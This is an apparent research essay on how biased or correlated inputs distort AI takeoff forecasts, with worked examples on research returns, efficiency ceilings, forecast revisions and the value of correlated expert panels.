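| Gain in efficiency | Years if r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Thousandfold | 2.0 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Millionfold | 6.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Infinite | never | never | 2.2 | 0.73 |

Using r = 1.2 when the true value is 0.8 makes a simulated tenfold gain arrive about a fifth too early, and a millionfold gain arrive in less than a quarter of the correct time. When the gain reaches a millionfold, progress with r = 1.2 is 16 times as fast as it was before automation and still accelerating, while progress with r = 0.8 has become slightly slower than before automation.

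An equally large error changes the outcome less when the true value is well above 1. If the true value is 1.6 and the modeller uses 2, the thousandfold gain takes 0.60 years instead of 0.71, and progress accelerates in both cases.

The direction of the bias from an error in λ also depends on r. If λ is too high, the simulated takeoff is too fast when r is above 1 and too slow when r is below 1, because φ equals λ·(1 − 1/r) and a higher λ moves it further from zero. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain from 0.96 to 0.75 years if r is 1.2, but lengthens it from 2.0 to 3.4 years if r is 0.8. At r = 1, changing λ has no effect.

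### How limits soften the effect

The infinite gains in the table cannot happen. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero when efficiency reaches its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress then begins to slow.

Forethought's median assumptions put the ceiling about 44 doublings away. If the worked case includes this ceiling, a run that starts at r = 1.2 stops accelerating after seven doublings, when progress is only about 25 percent faster than at the start. A run that starts with r at or just below 1 never accelerates. With the ceiling, putting r on the wrong side of 1 changes the maximum pace by about a quarter, whereas without it the first run would reach infinity and the second would not.

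However, the ceiling slightly increases the ratio between the two arrival times. Returns get worse in both runs, so the thousandfold gain takes 1.1 years from a starting r of 1.2 and 2.5 years from a starting r of 0.8.

Ord describes another limit, on how quickly the feedback loop can go from one AI system to an improved successor. Training runs and experiments probably cannot become arbitrarily short. If each round takes some minimum time and raises efficiency by a fixed proportion, growth settles at a fast but constant exponential rate. If this limits progress to ten times its historical pace, the thousandfold gain takes 0.74 years instead of 0.60 with r = 2. With r = 1.2, it still takes 0.96 years because that run never reaches the limit. A speed limit therefore reduces the harm from overestimating an r that is already well above 1, but not the harm from using 1.2 when the true value is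 0.8.

Optimistic inputs can change one result of a simulation much more than another, so checking only one result can hide their effect. Forethought ran a second version of its model that starts before full automation, with a median r of 1.7 instead of 1.2 and a more distant ceiling. The chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year rose only from 56 to 59 percent, but the chance of at least ten years' progress within one year rose from 17 to 32 percent. Forethought presumes that the higher inputs caused the second increase.

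### Central values and average outcomes

Even with unbiased inputs, running a model once with a central value for each parameter may not give the average outcome. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. In the worked case without a ceiling, a millionfold gain takes 6.7 years at r = 0.8 and 1.5 years at r = 1.2, for an average of 4.1 years. Running the model at r = 1 gives 2.5 years. The average is higher because lowering r to 0.8 adds about 4.2 years, while raising it to 1.2 saves only about 1 year.

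Medians can also mislead when several uncertain quantities are combined. Suppose a takeoff has two independent stages, each equally likely to last six months, one year or three years. Setting both stages to their median gives a total of two years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is three and a half years, because five of them include at least one three-year stage.

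The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in the project's model, the date from median parameters sometimes differs significantly from the median date across Monte Carlo runs. Confusing such figures can make a change of view look larger or smaller than it was. The project says that several newspapers, including the Guardian, compared the project's 2025 estimate of the most likely year with the new model's result at median parameters. These are different statistics, which accounts for part of the difference between the two numbers.

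### Reported uplift and the 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues compared a threshold of 15 percent more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the roughly 9 percent they inferred from self-reported uplift. The threshold comes from their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that the following product exceeds 1:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of log efficiency)

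They set r to 1 because they assume efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and index scores. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15.

To get the 9 percent, they assumed that uplift was negligible in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then spread the fourfold uplift that staff reported for Mythos Preview over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09 per point.

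If staff exaggerated the uplift, that would not weaken the conclusion that progress was still below the threshold. If the true uplift was 2, the return was only about 4 percent per point. Counting computing power as an input to research lowers the return further. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, even a fourfold uplift gives a return of only 3 percent per point. Uplift would have had to be about 12 to reach the threshold over 16 points.

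An error in r could make the survey's bias matter much more. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, counting all kinds of improvement together. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. By their method, a fourfold uplift would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold uplift would not.

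Averaging over the whole period may also hide a recent rise. Suppose uplift stayed near 1 for the first eight index points and rose to 4 over the last eight. The average return would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent return would be about 17 percent, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. Their estimate of 9 percent is too high for the whole period if staff exaggerated, but it could still be too low for what the newest models add.

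### A forecast that moved by three to five years

With median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon became easier, or September 2028 if not. The model the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 predicted one in December 2031, about three to five years later. About two years of the five-year change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

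Part of that reduction came from how the models interpolated the speedup from AI between the present and the superhuman coder. In the old model, AI that was halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute provided half of the eventual speedup, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the eventual speedup was 5 and AI started with almost no effect, the halfway speedup was about 2.2. The new model gives lower intermediate speedups. About half of the difference came from a bug, and the other half came from the old model's more optimistic interpolation method.

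Leaving out diminishing returns makes little difference to a forecast for next year but a large one to a forecast for several years ahead. Suppose AI makes research twice as productive at any given level of efficiency and never improves further, while human effort and computing power keep growing as before. In the old model, efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely, gaining an extra year's progress every year. In the law of motion, which includes diminishing returns through β, the growth rate drifts back to its old value. With β = 0.5, efficiency ends up 2^(1/0.5), or four times, as high as it would have been without AI. If efficiency normally triples every year, that lead never exceeds about 15 months of normal progress.

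Fixing these errors made the model more realistic but may not have made its forecast more accurate. If AI can replace a company's research staff in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, the old model's dates were closer to the truth than the corrected model's. The old model's exaggerated early speedups would then have partly offset other assumptions that were too pessimistic.

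## Correlated error from shared experts and reused estimates

Errors in a simulation's inputs can have a common cause. Experts who estimate the same parameter may all be wrong in the same direction, and then asking more experts barely helps. When estimates of different parameters come from the same people or data, one mistake can distort several estimates.

### How many experts a panel is worth

If experts' errors were independent, averaging many estimates would cancel most of the error, but errors they share do not cancel. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n experts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number is:

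n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

(Here ρ is a correlation, not the exponent in the formula for labour and compute.) Twelve experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. A thousand would be worth just under 2, because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose each expert's estimate of r is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the average of twelve estimates on a logarithmic scale is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7.

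Researchers cannot measure shared error from the answers alone. Twelve people answered the AI Futures Project's survey about research taste. If half the variance in their errors came from a mistake they all shared, the differences between their answers would reflect only the other half. A standard error calculated in the usual way from those differences would be 3.6 times too small. To estimate ρ, the correlation between respondents' errors, the project would have needed to ask them many questions with known answers.

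Experts in other fields often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated at that level, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. That number may be too low, because good forecasters also agree when they are right, so their errors may be less correlated than their judgements. But *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averaging more professional economic forecasters brings sharply diminishing gains, and that a model with equally correlated errors explains the pattern.

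Experts in the same field usually have similar training, read the same reports and discuss them with each other. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms an estimate by weighting several pieces of evidence, and the correlation between those pieces especially affects how correlated the experts' estimates are. Suppose one expert looks only at time horizons and another only at benchmark scores, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.8. Apart from random error, the experts' estimates will also have a correlation of 0.8, even though they used no data in common.

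### Errors that affect several parameters

Someone who generally expects too little of AI may give values that are too low for returns to research, for researcher uplift, and for how easily labour replaces compute. Suppose a simulated outcome is the product of three factors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The 95 percent range for each factor then spans a factor of 2.7 either side of its median. The range for the product depends on how closely the errors are correlated:

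| Correlation between each pair of errors | 95% range of the product, either side of the median | Chance that the product is over ten times its median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | factor of 8.6 | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | factor of 12.4 | 3.7% |

The median is the same in every row, so a modeller who reports only the median can ignore the correlation. But ignoring it could lead a modeller to underestimate the probability of a very fast takeoff by a factor of nine.

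Positively correlated errors reduce the uncertainty in a ratio such as r = g_A/g_R, because overstating both growth rates partly cancels out. If both growth rates have a log standard deviation of 0.5, the 95 percent range for r spans a factor of 4.0 either way when the errors are independent, but only 2.4 when their correlation is 0.6. A modeller therefore needs to know which way a shared error moves each input.

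### Numbers that reappear

Many takeoff models use the same few numbers:

| Number | Original evidence | Where it reappears |
|---|---|---|
| Staff growth of 0.85 to 0.88 a year (log) | headcounts at OpenAI and other AI companies | Ho and Whitfill's r for OpenAI; both of Tadepalli's ratios |
| Nine-month halving time for computing power in image recognition | one study of vision models | Davidson and Houlden's r; a sixth of the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency growth |
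| σ of 0.61 | estimates for capital and labour in the US economy | *GATE*; Tadepalli |
| Fourfold researcher uplift | a poll of Anthropic's staff | the 9 percent return estimated by Cunningham and colleagues; the AI Futures Project's doubling time for coding uplift |
| Labour exponent of 0.55 | Greenblatt's judgement | Kwa's conversion from uplift to speedup |

Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, 0.86, is the average of two others. The lower one is Ho and Whitfill's, based on OpenAI's staff numbers. The higher one comes from a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues and is based on headcounts for AI companies from Epoch AI, which also published Ho and Whitfill's article. The two figures' close agreement is weak evidence that either measures research effort correctly, because both count staff rather than researchers.

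Suppose the number of researchers really grew by only 0.6 a year. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio would rise from 1.07 to about 1.5, and his capability ratio from 3.45 to about 4.9. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI would rise only from 0.96 to 1.03, because they give staff a third of the weight in research effort. All three published figures would be too low for the same reason, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

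The evidence on efficiency growth comes from a small group of researchers. Neil Thompson is an author of three of the four studies Tadepalli combines. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote the fourth and co-wrote one of Thompson's three. Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on the chess estimate of r and on *GATE*.

σ gives the most misleading impression of agreement. Tadepalli cites three models of AI-driven growth that set it at 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, which look like three estimates of roughly the same value. But all three draw on studies of how capital replaces labour in the wider economy.

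Some of the people who write these papers also review them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who made the company-based estimates of σ, also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, as did Philip Trammell. Wu, Trammell, Tom Cunningham and Tom Davidson then commented on Tadepalli's paper. Anson Ho, Thomas Houlden and Thomas Kwa commented on the Cunningham paper. Reviewers who know the field this well catch many mistakes, but they are less likely to question an assumption they have used themselves.

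Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modelling behind the tenfold estimate of researcher uplift. Cotra notes that this estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12 times. The match is weaker support than it would be if the two figures were fully independent, because Cotra started from METR's assessment, and METR had looked at staff surveys as well as benchmark scores.

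### Independent draws in Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli draws his six inputs independently, arguing that they come from unrelated data sources. One input, the growth of research staff, is the denominator of both his ratios, so slow staff growth raises both. His simulation accounts for this by using the same draw in both ratios. Sharing the draw has little effect on how often both ratios exceed 1, because the capability ratio exceeds 1 in most draws. He reports that both exceed 1 in 49 percent of draws, compared with about 48 percent (0.56 × 0.85) if the ratios were independent.

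Some of the other inputs are more closely related than he assumes. Efficiency growth and the share of time-horizon growth due to software both depend on how fast algorithms have improved. If algorithms improved only half as fast as the estimates imply, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to 0.53 and the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 2.2. A single mistake could lower both ratios in this way, but independent draws would do so only by coincidence.

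Using one source for two inputs can also reduce error. Tadepalli deliberately used METR's tasks to estimate both how fast time horizons grow and how research work divides between short and long tasks. If METR underestimated how long its longest tasks take people, then time horizons grew faster than measured, but more of the work is in very long tasks than estimated. These two errors affect the estimated pace of automation in opposite directions, so they partly cancel.

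Tadepalli is also cautious in combining the four measurements of efficiency growth. He gives their average a log standard deviation of 0.40, the average of the four individual standard deviations. This is roughly right if all four errors move together. If they were independent, the figure would be about 0.3. The studies share many authors, so 0.40 seems the better choice.

### When reuse is reasonable

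Modellers may reuse a number because it is the best one available. Suppose the best measurement of efficiency growth has a log standard deviation of 0.3, and an independent alternative has one of 0.6. A modeller who used only the alternative for the sake of variety would have a worse model. The most accurate estimate would combine the two, giving the better measurement four fifths of the weight.

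This is a good defence of each model on its own, but it does not justify counting ten models that use the same measurement as ten pieces of evidence. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, examined how to combine judgments from experts who share information. If one paper averages datasets A and B, another averages A and C, and all three datasets are equally reliable, a reader who averages the two papers' results gives A half the weight, when each dataset should get a third.

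### Whether forecasters err in the same direction

Track records can reveal shared error. If forecasters' errors were independent and unbiased, about as many people would expect too much as too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic.

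The size of the errors varied a lot. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

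Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. He attributes his early errors to two things. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20. Anyone looking at the same charts in early 2025 could have made both mistakes.

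These misses are not independent evidence, however, because most of the questions depended on whether the faster trend would last. One wrong guess about that could have spoiled nearly all the answers. Experts had also been wrong at least once before. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. It reached that standard in 2025.

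Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath and a result of 40.7 percent. Forecasts for several other benchmarks were also fairly close, although AI scored 82 percent on the cybersecurity test Cybench, compared with a median forecast of 62 percent. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the *AI 2027* scenario had instead overestimated the pace of progress.

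Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research are more relevant to takeoff parameters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra thinks a naive reading of this result points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

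Greenblatt's forecast is consistent with assumptions others use. His earlier guess for serial acceleration was about 1.55. With a labour exponent of 0.55 and software responsible for two thirds of progress, this gives an overall speedup of about 1.2. Kwa's central estimate of uplift, 2.5, gives about 1.4 by the same method. Both speedups are below the AI speedup of about 1.7 implied by METR's figures, though the two estimates describe earlier months. Either uplift was higher than Greenblatt and Kwa thought, the exponent they share is too low, or METR's estimate is too high. If the exponent is wrong, every conversion that uses it has the same error.

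It seems safer for a modeller to allow for a larger shared error in either direction than to raise every parameter that forecasters have tended to underestimate. Raising them all could correct the same error twice. Todd says his forecasts improved after he fixed both mistakes in late 2025, and METR's report has already led many others to revise their views.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is a table that gives the source of every input, like the one Tadepalli publishes. Such tables would be more useful if they traced each value to the original measurements. For σ, the table would cite the studies of capital and labour as well as *GATE*. A source table lets readers see which models would share an error, though it doesn't make any of the numbers more accurate.

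New measurements would help more, because modellers could stop relying on a single source. Cunningham and colleagues list several that AI companies could publish:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company
- how research spending divides between people, data, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers
- what share of technical advances AI produces

Experts can also estimate how parameters are linked. A modeller could ask an expert for a median for uplift, then ask how it would change if r were one standard deviation higher than expected. Suppose both parameters have a log standard deviation of 0.5, so an r one standard deviation higher is about 1.65 times its median. If the expert would then raise the median for uplift by 35 percent, the implied correlation is 0.6, because e^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 1.35. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple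 Methods*, found that averaging several assessments of a correlation, from different experts or different methods, improves accuracy, though each additional assessment helps less.

Asking about the correlation between every pair of parameters is practical only when there are few parameters. Tadepalli's six inputs form 15 pairs, while the 33 parameters of the December 2025 AI Futures Model form 528. The answers also have to be consistent. If the correlation between A and B is 0.9, and so is the correlation between B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. It makes sense to ask only about the parameters that most affect the result.

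Modellers can also test the effect of correlation without asking anyone. In each Monte Carlo run, they draw one random number, Z, that applies to every parameter, and another, e, for each parameter separately. If all of these come from a standard normal distribution, a parameter's error in standard deviations is:

√ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · e

Every pair of errors then has correlation ρ. For parameters whose higher values slow takeoff, such as β, the modeller reverses the sign of Z. Running the simulation with ρ at 0, 0.3 and 0.6 shows whether the conclusions depend on it. This method suits errors that come from general optimism or pessimism about AI. For an error in one dataset, such as the headcounts, it is better to draw it once and apply it wherever the data appear.

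None of these methods makes the experts themselves less alike. To get experts who differ more, a modeller needs to recruit from separate communities. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between experts in the same community and 0.1 between experts in different ones. Two experts from different communities are then equivalent to 1.8 independent experts, about the same as twelve experts from a single community. Six experts from each of the two communities are equivalent to 2.9 independent experts.

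New recruits don't have to be as accurate as the existing experts. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 analysis by Robin Hogarth, which showed that adding people who lower a panel's average correlation can be better than adding the most accurate individuals. With the twelve experts whose correlation is 0.5, giving half the weight to an outsider whose errors are independent of theirs improves the estimate as long as the outsider's typical error is no more than about 27 percent larger than each expert's.

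It is harder to find outsiders whose errors are independent. Superforecasters mostly come from outside AI research, yet in Todd's comparison they erred in the same direction as the AI experts, and by more. People who know little about a technology may all assume it will change slowly. Company leaders erred in the other direction, but they have a commercial interest in optimism. People who have run large research programmes in other fields might be better recruits, at least for questions about λ and σ, because they have seen what happens when a team grows faster than its equipment.

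Test questions with known answers would show how independent the experts' errors are. If twelve experts' errors were independent, and each expert's median was equally likely to be too high or too low, ten or more medians would fall on the same side of the truth only about 4 percent of the time. If that happens on half the questions, the experts share a large error, and weighting them by past performance will not remove it.
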